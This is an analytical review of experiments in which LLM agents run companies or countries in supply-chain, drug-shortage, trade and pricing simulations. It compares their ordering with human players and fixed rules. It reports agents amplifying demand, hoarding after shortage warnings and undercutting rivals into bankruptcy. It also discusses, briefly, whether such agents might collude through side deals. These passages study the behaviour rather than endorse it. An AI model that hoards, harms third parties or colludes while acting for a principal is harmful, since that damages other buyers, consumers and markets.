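α is how quickly a player closes a gap, and β is how fully the player counts beer that is still on its way. Costs are lowest when both equal 1. If a player is 4 cases short and orders 4 extra, a player with a β of 1 counts those cases and orders no more extra. A player with a β of 0 ignores them and orders another 4 each week until the first delivery, which adds up to 16 extra cases after four weeks. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes. Most players blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves.

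Sterman's players did not know how demand would develop, so some caution made sense. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, reduced this uncertainty by telling 44 students that weekly demand was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 8, and left this on the board throughout the game. The variance of orders still increased at 82% of the links between companies. On average, players ordered 0.24 cases less for each extra case in stock but only 0.03 less for each extra case on order, and all 44 gave too little weight to beer on order.

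In a second experiment, every player could see the stocks of all four companies. Variance increased at 69% of the links, and the improvement over the first experiment came mainly from the companies furthest from the customer. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated this comparison at two universities in *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*. According to figures in Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, the median variance of orders fell from 20 to 18 at one university and from 31 to 20 at the other, but only the second fall was statistically significant.

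Croson and Donohue gave their players a shared goal by paying them according to the cost of the whole supply chain. Their experiments show that people produce the bullwhip effect even when they share a goal, know the demand and can see each other's stocks.

### Over-ordering when supply is short

Companies outside the laboratory have further reasons to amplify demand. Hau Lee and colleagues named four in 1997, which Croson and Donohue list:

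- Companies treat incoming orders as forecasts, as in the table above.
- They save up orders and place them in batches.
- They buy ahead when prices are low.
- They order more than they need when a supplier rations its goods.

Rationing is the closest of these to a food crisis. Suppose four mills need 100 tonnes of grain each, and a supplier with only 200 tonnes shares it in proportion to their orders. If all four order 100, each gets 50. If one orders 200, it gets 80 and the others get 40 each. If all four order 200, each still gets 50, but orders now total 800 tonnes when the mills need only 400. As with export restrictions, a mill gains by inflating its order only if the others don't all do the same. A supplier who takes the orders at face value will also think the shortage is much worse than it is.

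The beer game can show how agents handle delay and poor information, but not how they compete for scarce goods, because each company has only one customer and the factory has unlimited capacity.

### AI agents against student teams

Long and colleagues put an AI agent in each of the four positions and ran every setting 30 times. Their headline result comes from 20-week games, in which the best group of AI agents had an average cost of 652, 80% below the student teams' average of 3,207. The winning model is very small, though the paper identifies it as Qwen2.5 3B in the results table and Qwen-3 4B in the text.

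The student average is a weak benchmark, because 4 of the 11 teams account for three quarters of the total cost, even after Long and colleagues dropped a twelfth team whose cost was 208,920. The saving is 62% against the median team, which spent 1,735. The best team spent 696, and the Qwen agents came close without any help, averaging 728. GPT-5 mini agents averaged 2,142, which is 33% below the student average but 23% above the median. The older GPT-4o mini averaged 7,093, worse than all but two student teams.

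Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in orders, using Croson and Donohue's random demand and four models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. The median variance of the agents' orders was between 12 and 23, not far below the human medians of 20 and 31. The average variance was between 29 and 58 for the agents, but 1,148 and 8,434 for the human players. The agents did better mainly by avoiding the extreme orders that a few people placed.

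AI agents that make a single ordering decision well can still destabilize a supply chain. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that a few models, including GPT-4.1, avoided common human errors when choosing one order for one selling season, but did poorly at limiting the bullwhip effect. AI agents are also an unreliable guide to how people would behave. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave models the tasks from nine operations experiments. The models usually reproduced the main effect, but the spread of their answers often differed from people's.

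### Identical games with different outcomes

An average can hide costly failures. Long and colleagues repeated a 25-week game 30 times with the same demand, rules and instructions:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

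They call the underlying problem *agent bullwhip*: the growth, along a supply chain or over time, in how much AI agents' orders differ between identical runs. Let q(k, t) be the order of company k in week t, counting from the retailer upwards. Along the chain, agent bullwhip occurs when

Ψ = Var[q(k, t)] / Var[q(k − 1, t)] > 1

Var is the variance across runs, not across weeks. Suppose that in week 15 of three runs, the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The variances are 2/3 and 32/3, so Ψ, the wholesaler's variance divided by the retailer's, is 16. Amplification over time occurs when a company's orders vary more between runs in week t + 1 than in week t.

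A fixed program that overreacts to demand has a high ordinary bullwhip ratio but no agent bullwhip, because it places the same orders in every run. Its owner can therefore see its mistakes in a test. With the Qwen agents, retailers' orders barely differed between runs, but distributors' and factories' orders differed widely, and increasingly so as the weeks passed. The same happened when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand were not the cause.

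The simplified game explains why small differences grow. If a retailer orders one extra case at random, the wholesaler orders two extra that week, to replace the case and raise its stock, and one fewer the next week. The variance of an order is proportional to the square of such changes, so the wholesaler's is 2² + 1² = 5 times the retailer's. Long and colleagues derive the general result for companies that smooth their forecasts:

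Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

Γ is the minimum factor by which variance grows at each company, λ is the weight of the latest order in the forecast, and θ is the number of weeks of expected demand that a company wants in stock or on order. When λ and θ are both 1, Γ is 5, as above. With a cautious forecast (λ = 0.2) and θ = 3, Γ is 2.6, so a random disturbance at the retailer causes at least 2.6³, or about 18, times as much variance at the factory. The derivation explains the mechanism but does not predict the exact size of the amplification in the game, because it allows negative orders and the game does not.

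### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model more reliable is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this for every order, with 10 samples and then with 100. Orders still varied widely between runs and included extreme values. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

Their explanation is that the model has no sound ordering policy. It overreacts to backlogs and doesn't account for beer already on its way, and a hundred samples repeat the same error. This explains why the orders are bad, but not why they differ between runs. A consistent error would produce the same bad orders every time, so some randomness must remain after the vote.

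Near-ties would have this effect. Suppose the model answers "8 cases" 55% of the time and "20 cases" 45% of the time. The answer of 20 still wins about 38% of votes among 10 samples, counting ties as half, and about 16% of votes among 100. A game has 100 decisions (four companies over 25 weeks), so the less frequent answer is likely to win a few times. Each time, it changes the stocks that later decisions depend on. From then on, even perfectly consistent agents would order differently, because they face different situations.

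### Budget caps and shared demand data

Long and colleagues had more success when they limited what the agents could order or gave them better information. These are average costs in the 20-week game:

| Model | No help | Budget cap | Customer demand shared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | 1,765 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,235 | 1,559 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 708 | 678 | 652 |
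| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | 4,383 | not reported |

The cap is a guardrail outside the model that blocks any order that would take an agent over a fixed budget. It stops an overreacting agent from passing a huge order up the line, but does not improve the agent's reasoning. In the 25-week game, a cap of twice total customer demand lowered the Qwen agents' average cost by 22% and their highest cost by 45%. The standard deviation fell from 26% to 12% of the average.

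Setting that cap requires a figure for total demand, which the researchers had but a real buyer would not. If a buyer bases the cap on a normal year, it may be too low when a supplier fails and the buyer most needs to order elsewhere.

Sharing demand data lets every agent see what customers bought that week, so a wholesaler can tell a real rise in sales from a retailer's restocking. A five-week demand history with an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69%, but newer models did worse with it than with the current week's figure alone.

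Data on stocks and deliveries helped little in this study and often made the bullwhip effect worse. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found lower costs and steadier orders in every group of agents that could see all four companies' stocks and backlogs. However, those agents were also instructed to use the shared data "to make globally optimal decisions", and the other agents had no similar instruction. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the new goal.

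### Training on experience from the whole chain

Long and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on the game. In each round, one model played all four companies in a group of simulated games. The training program compared each order with the orders that the same company placed in the same week of the other games, and made the model more likely to repeat orders that led to lower costs than the rest of the group. The model learned from all four companies' orders, but during play each copy received information only about its own company.

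After training, the average cost of the 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952, and the highest from 2,847 to 1,353. The standard deviation was 13% of the average, half its earlier level. No company ordered 100 or more cases in any week, even without a budget cap. Adding a cap after training brought only a small further gain.

Long and colleagues then trained four separate models, each on the costs and experience of one company. These agents did worse than untrained ones. The most successful of the four scoring methods they tried for the single model also judged each order by the ordering company's own costs from that week on, so both kinds of training seem to have rewarded agents for keeping their own costs down. This casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that agents need feedback on the cost of the whole chain. The clearer difference is that the single model learned from every position,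 which also gave it four times as much experience.

If that is the reason, competing firms might benefit without a common goal by all licensing a model that someone else had trained on every position in the chain. But copies of one model are likely to share its errors, as trading agents do. The training also covered only changes in customer demand, and nobody has tested whether the trained model keeps its orders steady when a supplier loses its stock.

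### Companies that keep their own score

In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), each agent runs a separate company in a supply chain made up of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a materials supplier. The retailer, for example, buys at $100 a unit and sells at $120. Each company starts with $2,500 and 24 units, cannot borrow, pays $1 per period to store a unit, and loses any sale it cannot fill. Its score is its final cash plus the purchase value of its stock, and it is disqualified if it fills less than 90% of what its customer orders.

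Amar tested three small models in 12-period games, with three random sequences of customer demand, or seeds. For comparison, she also ran two fixed programs. One orders exactly what its customer ordered. The other follows a textbook rule that forecasts demand and keeps a safety stock. The table gives average bullwhip ratios in games without a disruption:

| Agents | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier | Decisions to order nothing |
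|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order what the customer ordered | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Textbook rule | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 | 47% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 | 60% |

On average, all three models amplified swings in customer demand at every company, but the swings did not grow steadily up the chain. Luna's supplier, for instance, had a lower amplification ratio than its factory. The textbook rule also amplifies swings in demand, so a high ratio alone does not prove an agent is incompetent.

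Much of the amplification came from batching. A typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. These orders average 10.5 units a period, close to customer demand of about 12, but the distributor receives several large orders in a row and then none. Real companies batch orders to save on paperwork or transport, but orders in this game have no fixed cost.

Large stocks make some sense for a company that considers only its own profit. A retailer loses $20 of profit on each missed sale, as much as it costs to store a unit for 20 periods. But in five of the six combinations of model and condition (with or without a fire at the supplier's plant), the four companies together scored lower when agents placed the orders than when the fixed programs did.

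The agents could post short public messages, under rules that banned payments between companies and deals that hurt customers. Most messages shared orders, stocks or forecasts, yet the swings remained. None proposed a side deal involving money, but this is weak evidence that such agents would not collude. They had no means of paying each other, they knew that the organisers recorded violations, and Amar's search for key phrases might have missed a subtler proposal.

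### Ratios that changed seventeenfold

In the first round of games, some calls to the models returned no answer, 22 out of 288 in DeepSeek's case. The software counted each of these as an order of zero, which made the agents look more erratic than they were. Amar corrected the record-keeping and ran the DeepSeek and Luna games again. Luna's games with a supplier fire had no failed calls in either round, so they show how much the model's own randomness matters. These are the bullwhip ratios in the first and second runs:

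| Seed | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0, then 13.6 | 10.5, then 65.2 | 88.6, then 132.6 | 8.0, then 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3, then 8.5 | 5.9, then 36.6 | 6.9, then 113.4 | 6.6, then 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2, then 14.3 | 14.2, then 13.7 | 83.1, then 52.2 | 94.2, then 28.0 |

The retailer's ratio rose by no more than 35%, while one supplier's rose 17-fold. This looks like agent bullwhip in a second game with different models, although Amar did not calculate Ψ. It also means three seeds are too few to rank the models or to measure how they react to a fire. In both rounds, DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than the program that copies its customer's orders, and DeepSeek amplified it more than the textbook rule. Amar ran GLM only once.

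### Whose costs an agent counts

An agent's objective matters when an order helps one company and hurts another. Suppose 10 extra cases would save a retailer an expected $8 in backlog costs, add $5 in storage costs, and leave the wholesaler $10 worse off. An agent working only for the retailer would order them because the retailer gains $3, while an agent responsible for the whole chain would not, because the chain would lose $7. Agents working for separate companies face this choice all the time, and better reasoning does not remove it and may help them find more orders of this kind.

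It would be natural to read Long and colleagues as the case with a shared goal, Amar as the case with separate goals, and the difference between them as the effect of the objective. Too much else differs:

| | Long and colleagues | Amar |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled orders | Wait as a backlog | Lost |
| Customer demand | Rises once, from 4 to 8 | Random, about 12 |
| Messages between agents | None | Public board |
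| Length | 20 or 25 weeks | 12 periods |
| Games | 30 per setting | 3 per setting, repeated for two models |
| Main measure | Cost, and differences between runs | Bullwhip ratio |

The studies also use different models, and neither includes the strongest ones of late 2026. The difference between the goals given to the agents is unclear too. In their sample instruction, Long and colleagues tell the retailer to "minimize your total supply chain costs" but then list only the retailer's own costs, so an agent could easily take this to mean its own company's costs.

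Jiang and colleagues come closer to answering the question. Each of their agents had to minimise its own cost in a standard beer game, which they played 32 times in each setting. In a chain of four weaker agents, replacing one above the retailer with a stronger model lowered that company's cost but raised the others' costs by more, so the total rose. Four stronger agents had a lower total cost than four weaker ones. Without shared data, for example, the total averaged 487 with DeepSeek-R1 in every position and 751 with DeepSeek-V3. But the study has no group that aimed for the lowest total cost without also seeing everyone's stocks, so it cannot isolate the effect of the objective either.

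A direct test would keep the game, model and data the same and change only the sentence about whose costs to minimise. Rewording the objective can change costs substantially. When Long and colleagues replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, the average cost fell 44% for GPT-4o mini and 15% for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen. The test would also need many runs. If the standard deviation of cost were 45% of the average, as it was for GPT-5 mini, 30 games of each version could reliably detect only a difference of about a third or more.

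Even that test would not measure the feedback gain, because prices are fixed in both games. It would also leave out competition for scarce supplies, since every company in both games has only one customer.

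## AI agents that receive a warning of shortage

In the beer game, the surprise comes from customers, but hoarding in a food crisis more often starts with news that supply might fail. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) put AI agents in that situation in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*. Their supply chain has four companies, as in the beer game: an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. They added a port between the factory and the importer.

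A round lasts one day. Consumers want between 0 and 8 units a day, 4 on average, and goods arrive four days after a company orders them. Storage and backlogs cost the same per unit as in the beer game, but companies pay daily. A typhoon then approaches the port:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | A warning gives a 50% chance that the port will close |
| 12 | Last day on which the importer can order goods that arrive before a closure |
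| 15 | An update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30% |
| 16 | The port authority announces its decision |
| 17–19 | The port closes, or stays open |
| 20 | A closed port reopens, but needs about 12 days to clear the waiting cargo |

Each warning gives the true probability that the port will close. The 50% figure comes from satellite records of 136 ports during 240 storms. When a storm passed within 400 km of a port, ship arrivals fell sharply in 46% of cases.

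Every chain also ran without warnings, so that the companies learned of a closure only on day 16. The difference gives the value of the warning:

value = expected cost without the warning − expected cost with it

A company can always ignore a warning, which would make its value zero. A negative value therefore means that the response did harm.

### How much extra stock a warning justifies

Joo and colleagues measured responses against a simple buffer, equal to the shortage that the importer should expect:

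buffer = probability of closure × days closed × daily demand

A 50% warning gives a buffer of 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units. If an update raises the warning to 70%, the buffer becomes 8.4 units, and if it lowers the warning to 30%, the buffer becomes 3.6. The simulation added multiples of this buffer to a standard ordering rule, which tops up each company's stock to a fixed target, and ran the rule on 1,000 random sequences of demand. The table shows the value of the warning.

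| Size of buffer | Importer stocks up | All four companies stock up |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the expected shortage | +5.1 | −2.0 |
| The expected shortage | −0.9 | −62.8 |
| Four times the expected shortage | −110.9 | −787.6 |

The whole chain costs about 594 when the port stays open, and a closure without warning adds 115.5. The best response, in which the importer alone holds a buffer of half the expected shortage, gains only 6.3. A full buffer wastes much more when the port stays open and saves slightly less when the port closes, because the factory cannot fill the extra orders at once.

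### How the other companies drain the importer

The retailer and wholesaler do not buy through the port, but they run short if the importer does. The timing makes it harmful for them to stock up too, although it seems prudent. Suppose each company adds a buffer of 6 units on day 11. The retailer orders 6 extra units from the wholesaler, which passes that order on to the importer and orders 6 more for itself. By day 15 the importer has received orders for 12 extra units.

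The importer normally has about 4 units to spare, and the 6 it ordered on day 11 arrive in time, which gives it 10. It then ships 12, so it is 2 units short before the port closes. It cannot restock in time because the wholesaler's extra orders reach it on day 13 at the earliest, and anything it orders then arrives after the port has closed. If the importer alone had stocked up, it would have started the closure with 10 spare units, against an average demand of 12 over the three days.

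In the simulations, when a closure followed a 70% update, the chain's costs were 77.6 higher if all four companies stocked up than if none did. The importer's backlog rose from 107.9 to 146.6 unit-days (one unit-day is one unit owed for one day). The chain paid to store goods at the retailer while also paying penalties on goods the importer owed.

Consumers did benefit, however. The retailer's backlog, the units it owed consumers, fell by 42%. The cost measure doesn't show this because it counts a unit owed to a wholesaler the same as a unit owed to a consumer.

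### Responses of four models

Joo and colleagues then used a single model to run all four companies. They tested four models this way, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic. Each company had a separate agent, which saw that company's records and the public warnings but not the other companies' stocks. Each model played ten sequences of demand.

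The reaction index is a chain's extra orders during the warning divided by the extra orders under the rule when the importer has a full buffer. The table shows extra orders for the case where the update raises the chance of a shortage to 70%.

| Chain | Reaction index | Importer's extra orders | Retailer's and wholesaler's extra orders | Value of the warning | Sequences with higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
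| Rule, full buffer at importer | 1 | 8.0 | 0 | +2.0 | not reported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 | 4.0 | 1.7 | −17.0 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 | 9.2 | 7.7 | −26.3 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.34 | 15.5 | 15.7 | −61.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 | 10.6 | 12.4 | −169.4 | 10 of 10 |

Three of the four chains ordered more than the expected shortage justified. Average cost was higher with the warning in all four, by about 3% for Terra, 4% for Sol, 7% for Opus and 16% for Sonnet. Only the increases for Opus and Sonnet were statistically significant. Ten sequences are too few to tell whether the warning raised costs for Terra and Sol, or which of the two did better.

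All four models ordered too much when judged against the rule with the best buffer. That rule ordered 7 extra units in total, while the Terra chain ordered 12.5. Terra's orders look reasonable on the index because it compares them with a full buffer, which is twice the size of the best one.

The index also counts the same unit more than once as an order passes up the chain, so an index of 3.34 does not mean that 3.34 times as many goods entered the chain. Sol's importer ordered only 15% more than the rule's importer, and Sonnet's ordered about a third more. Much of the excess came from retailers and wholesalers, although every prompt showed where the port was. A budget cap like the one Long and colleagues tested would limit the size of such orders, but it would not help the agents work out which company should stock up.

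False alarms caused most of the loss for Terra (83%) and Sol (90%), and nearly half of it for Opus and Sonnet. On day 15, the chance that the port would close fell to 30%. This news came too late to undo earlier orders, and the agents made little use of it. The rule ordered 1.9 units less than normal that day, while Terra ordered about the normal amount and Sonnet still ordered 5.4 units more. Even when the port did close, no chain gained on average.

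### Why the Sonnet chain lost most

Opus ordered more than Sonnet during the warning and lost much less, so the size of the reaction cannot explain Sonnet's loss. Ordering rules with the same reaction index as Sonnet lost only 23 to 37.

Sonnet ordered later than the other models, placing 27% of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, when they could still help, compared with 38% to 51% for the others. From day 16 to day 19 it ordered 30.8 units more than it did in the same closure without a warning, while the others ordered less. Its wholesaler kept drawing on an importer that could not restock. When the port closed after a 70% update, the importer's backlog tripled from 63.7 to 191.3 unit-days, and this increase accounted for most of the added cost.

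Sonnet also largely ignored goods already on their way. Sterman's human players counted about 34% of such goods when they decided on a new order. Terra, Sol and Opus counted between 47% and 90%, depending on the company, but Sonnet counted at most 27%, and its retailer and factory ordered more when more goods were already coming. The agents gave the amount on order too little weight even though the prompt included it every day. Jiang and colleagues found the same bias in every group of agents they tested, including those with reasoning models.

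None of this appeared in the orders during normal weather. All four models ordered more steadily than consumers bought, and the bullwhip ratio was below 1 at every company.

Joo and colleagues sampled each decision only once, and some bullwhip ratios changed 17-fold when Amar reran identical supply-chain games. Chance probably doesn't explain why costs were higher in all ten sequences, but the exact losses could change in a rerun. No people played the typhoon game, so it also can't show whether AI agents hoard more than human managers would.

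### Importers that buy early in a food crisis

In a food crisis, importing governments are in the wholesaler's position, and exporters' warehouses hold the stock that should cover the shortage. A government that buys ahead moves grain from a warehouse that could supply any country to a reserve that supplies only its own. The Philippine rice tenders of 2008 had this effect.

Early buying is more harmful in trade than in the game because grain that one country buys early may be missing in another. The companies in the typhoon chain all serve the same consumers, so units that leave the importer early still reach the people who need them.

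Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, analyses the over-ordering that rationing encourages in networks where firms have several suppliers and several customers. Over-ordering never lowers the total amount delivered, but it can cause shortages for customers who have no connection to the original shock.

Suppose a mill buys half its grain from each of two suppliers, and one of them has a bad harvest. The mill raises both orders by half to try to get enough. The other supplier can deliver 110 tonnes and normally sells 50 to this mill and 50 to a second mill. It now has orders for 75 and 50, so it can fill only 88% of each. The first mill gets 66 tonnes from it, and the second gets 44 instead of 50, although its only supplier lost none of its harvest.

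A country in the healthy supplier's position could respond by banning exports, which would be the next step of a cascade. The typhoon game leaves this step out because its importer must ship whatever it has in stock.

The typhoon study also suggests that official market information, even when accurate, helps only if its recipients respond in proportion. All four companies received accurate warnings at the same moment, much as governments receive reports from AMIS, but costs still rose because the companies' responses were disproportionate.

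### Drug-shortage alerts

In *ShortageSim*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied warnings given in words rather than as a probability. LLM agents play the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), two to ten manufacturers of a drug, and a single buyer for many hospitals. Each round represents three months. When a manufacturer loses capacity, the FDA agent decides whether to issue an alert. Other manufacturers can pay to expand, which takes effect one round later, and the buyer can order more than patients need and store the rest. Storing a unit costs a tenth of its price, and failing to supply a patient costs slightly more than the price.

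The buyer and the manufacturers all see the FDA's alerts. The buyer also sees how much arrives, but not what has happened in the factories, and the manufacturers cannot see each other's output.

Cui and colleagues compared simulated shortages with 51 real ones from 2023 and 2024. In the 11 cases where a manufacturer had discontinued a product, shortages simulated with GPT-4o lasted 4.5% longer than the real ones on average. When the same model predicted the whole course of a shortage from a single prompt, the predicted shortages were 28.3% too short. In the 40 cases with no stated cause, the simulated shortages were 34.8% too short, a larger error than the single prompt's 23.1%.

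Without any FDA alerts, the simulated shortages in the group of 11 were 19.1% too long, compared with 4.5% with alerts. Cui and colleagues conclude that alerts help to end shortages, but their measure makes the size of this benefit hard to judge. Each simulation stops at the point when the real shortage ended, and a shortage that is still open then counts as one quarter too long. Since the real shortages lasted six quarters on average, the highest possible score is around 20%, so many of the simulated shortages without alerts were probably still open when the simulation stopped. The simulation also defines a shortage as orders minus supply, so a buyer who keeps ordering extra can prolong a shortage after every patient has the drug.

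Cui and colleagues compared an FDA that warned of possible shortages with one that waited until a shortage was confirmed. Early warning raised the buyer's average stockpiling from 7.7% to 16.9%. Total supply hardly changed because manufacturers were unsure that the demand would last and mostly did not expand.

Stockpiling therefore more than doubled, but from a low level. If the percentages refer to patients' needs, total orders rose by about 8.5%. The result comes from the 40 cases that the simulation reproduced poorly, and Cui and colleagues give no margin of error for it. The buyer was also told that stockpiling "should ONLY be used when credible shortage signals appear, such as FDA alerts", so an agent that stockpiles after an alert is partly following instructions.

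Agents that ran the same model and received the same alert did not always act alike. In a simulated market with nine manufacturers, one responded to an alert by expanding its capacity by 30%, and another did not expand because it expected its competitors to do so. Such differences would make the agents' behaviour less correlated, though this is a single example that Cui and colleagues selected.

Data on real purchases give limited support to the stockpiling result. *Early observations of Tier-3 drug shortages on purchasing trends across Canada* tracked purchases of three drugs after the Canadian government gave their shortages its most serious rating. A month later, purchases were 15% to 25% higher, but the increase was statistically significant for only one drug. Six months after the rating, purchases of that drug were slightly below their earlier level, as one would expect if buyers had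 brought orders forward.

Drug warnings also come true less often than the typhoon warning. *Drug Shortages Prior to and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* examined 731 reports of supply problems in the United States from 2017 to 2021. Only 14% were associated with a shortage, defined as a fall in sales of at least a third. In the typhoon game, a 14% chance would justify a buffer of 0.14 × 3 × 4 = 1.7 units. An agent that treated every report as a 50% risk would order 6 units, about three and a half times the justified amount. But some reports may not have been followed by a shortage because they prompted action in time.

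### Differences between the typhoon game and real trade

The prompt in the typhoon study set the goal as "lowest total cost of all four companies". An agent working for one country or firm would probably hoard more, though storage costs would still limit it. When all four companies in the rule-based chain stocked up, the retailer's backlog in a closure fell by 27.7 unit-days, while the importer's rose by 38.7. An agent working only for the retailer would have no reason to take the importer's increase into account. Joo and colleagues did not test separate goals, so the size of the difference is unknown.

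The models also ran at low reasoning effort. More reasoning would probably reduce arithmetic mistakes, such as ordering too late or forgetting goods in transit, but the evidence is mixed. Opus reasoned before most of its replies and still ordered the most. Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning models lowered costs, but the variance of orders still grew by 80% along the chain, compared with 82% for the weaker model. For agents with rival principals, more reasoning could help or hurt, because an agent that reasons better may also realize sooner that it should buy before the others do.

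Agents in the game could not cancel orders. If they could have, they would have lost less from false alarms, which caused most of the loss for Terra and Sol. Sonnet would have benefited less, since it went on ordering extra after the good news. But a buyer who can cancel freely risks little by ordering too much, so suppliers would face large orders that might be cancelled. Cancellation would probably help the buyer, but its effect on the whole market cannot be judged from this study.

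Supply was more secure in the game than in a food crisis. The typhoon only delayed goods, and the factory could always make more. After a failed harvest, some orders placed late would never be filled. This gives each buyer a stronger reason to order early, which probably makes real hoarding worse than hoarding in the game.

Fixed prices are the hardest difference to assess. In a real market, early buying raises the price, and an agent might respond by buying less or might infer that a shortage is coming. Sanabria's model includes one way a higher price increases orders. A firm that buys grain for 40 and sells it for 100 should hold enough to meet demand 60% of the time, which is its margin divided by the selling price. If the selling price rises to 160 before the firm's costs rise, that share becomes 75%. With demand that typically varies by 10 tonnes, its safety stock should grow from 2.5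 to 6.7 tonnes.

That calculation applies to a merchant who profits from a high price. A government that buys food for its population loses when the price is high. It might wait for the price to fall, which would lower g in the feedback formula, or buy at once before the price rises further, which would raise g. Prices were fixed in both the typhoon game and ShortageSim, so neither study shows which an AI agent would choose.

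## AI agents acting for rival countries and firms

The agents in the typhoon game shared a goal, but agents acting for rival governments or firms would not. Several experiments from 2026 give each agent its own interests, in settings such as trade deals, price wars and shared fisheries.

### Trade deals between six countries

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates five years of trade between six invented countries. Each country has private targets for how much of certain products to import and export. Once a year, the countries' agents negotiate in pairs for up to 50 rounds and can sign deals that change an importer's tariff or the share of a product it buys from a particular supplier. The software rejects deals that nobody could carry out and calculates actual deliveries every quarter.

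A deal between an importer and one supplier reduces the market share of suppliers that took no part in it. Suppose an importer buys 48% of a product from A, 32% from B and 20% from C, and then agrees to raise C's share to 30%. A and B divide the remaining 70% in proportion to their earlier shares, so A's share falls to 42% and B's to 28%.

Other buyers can lose too, because exporters ration deliveries when orders exceed their capacity. Suppose a shock has halved an exporter's capacity to 50 units, and two importers with equal priority order 60 and 40. The exporter divides the 50 units in proportion to their orders, so they get 30 and 20. If the first importer signs a deal that raises its order to 85, it gets 34 and the second gets 16.

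Kong and colleagues compared five designs in 100 games. In each game one design ran three countries and another ran the other three. The final score, out of 100, combines growth, unemployment, inflation, the trade balance and progress towards the trade targets.

| Design | Agreement rate | Final score | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
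| LLM | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| LLM with a memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

TACTIC, the researchers' own design, keeps a profile of each opponent and learns from how earlier deals turned out. All three LLM designs ran on GPT-4o-mini, the old model that did badly in the beer game.

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to what deals are worth. Their results support this only partly, since both measures rank the five designs in the same order. But the agreement rate doesn't reflect the size of the differences. It rises by 40 points between fixed rules and the plain LLM while the score rises by 10, whereas between the plain LLM and TACTIC it rises by 10 points and the score by almost 12. The measures can differ this way because some agreements achieve much more than others. In one negotiation, a vague agreement on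 access for machinery reduced the unmet part of the exporter's target only from 24% to 21%, while in another, a narrow deal with a specific share and tariff reduced it to 10%.

In the energy shock, one exporter loses half its capacity in the first quarter and never regains it. Scores fell by 42% for the plain LLM, 38% for the LLM with memory and 25% for TACTIC. A second shock closes one high-technology export link and adds a prohibitive tariff, which resembles an export ban, except that the researchers impose it. Under this shock, scores fell by 32%, 30% and 17%, respectively. We can't tell from these figures whether the agents made either shock worse, because part of each fall comes from the lost trade itself. Testing this would require running the same shock with every country's policies held fixed.

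Agents could also act without a partner's consent by changing their import barriers, their exposure to particular trade links or their subsidies to domestic industry. Kong and colleagues do not report how often agents used these measures or whether they used them more after a shock, so it is unknown whether a country short of energy protected itself in response at the others' expense.

TACTIC also improved with practice. Over 20 games against the plain LLM, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version with no memory of earlier games reached 65.2. Kong and colleagues don't report the opponents' scores for these games, so some of the improvement may have come from winning supplies that other countries would otherwise have received.

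### Sellers that undercut each other

Competition can also push prices too low. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five LLM-run firms sell the same product for 365 days. A unit costs $1, and each firm pays $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers arrive each day. Each looks at three randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. If sales split evenly, a firm sells 6 units a day and must charge at least $1.33 to break even. A firm that runs out of cash leaves for good.

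| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Most of them failed, and the survivors then charged more than three times the cost. The GPT-5.4 firms followed a similar pattern. The Sonnet firms settled on a stable price without help. Each model played only three games, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 0 and 13 bankruptcies out of 15 firms is unlikely to be due to chance.

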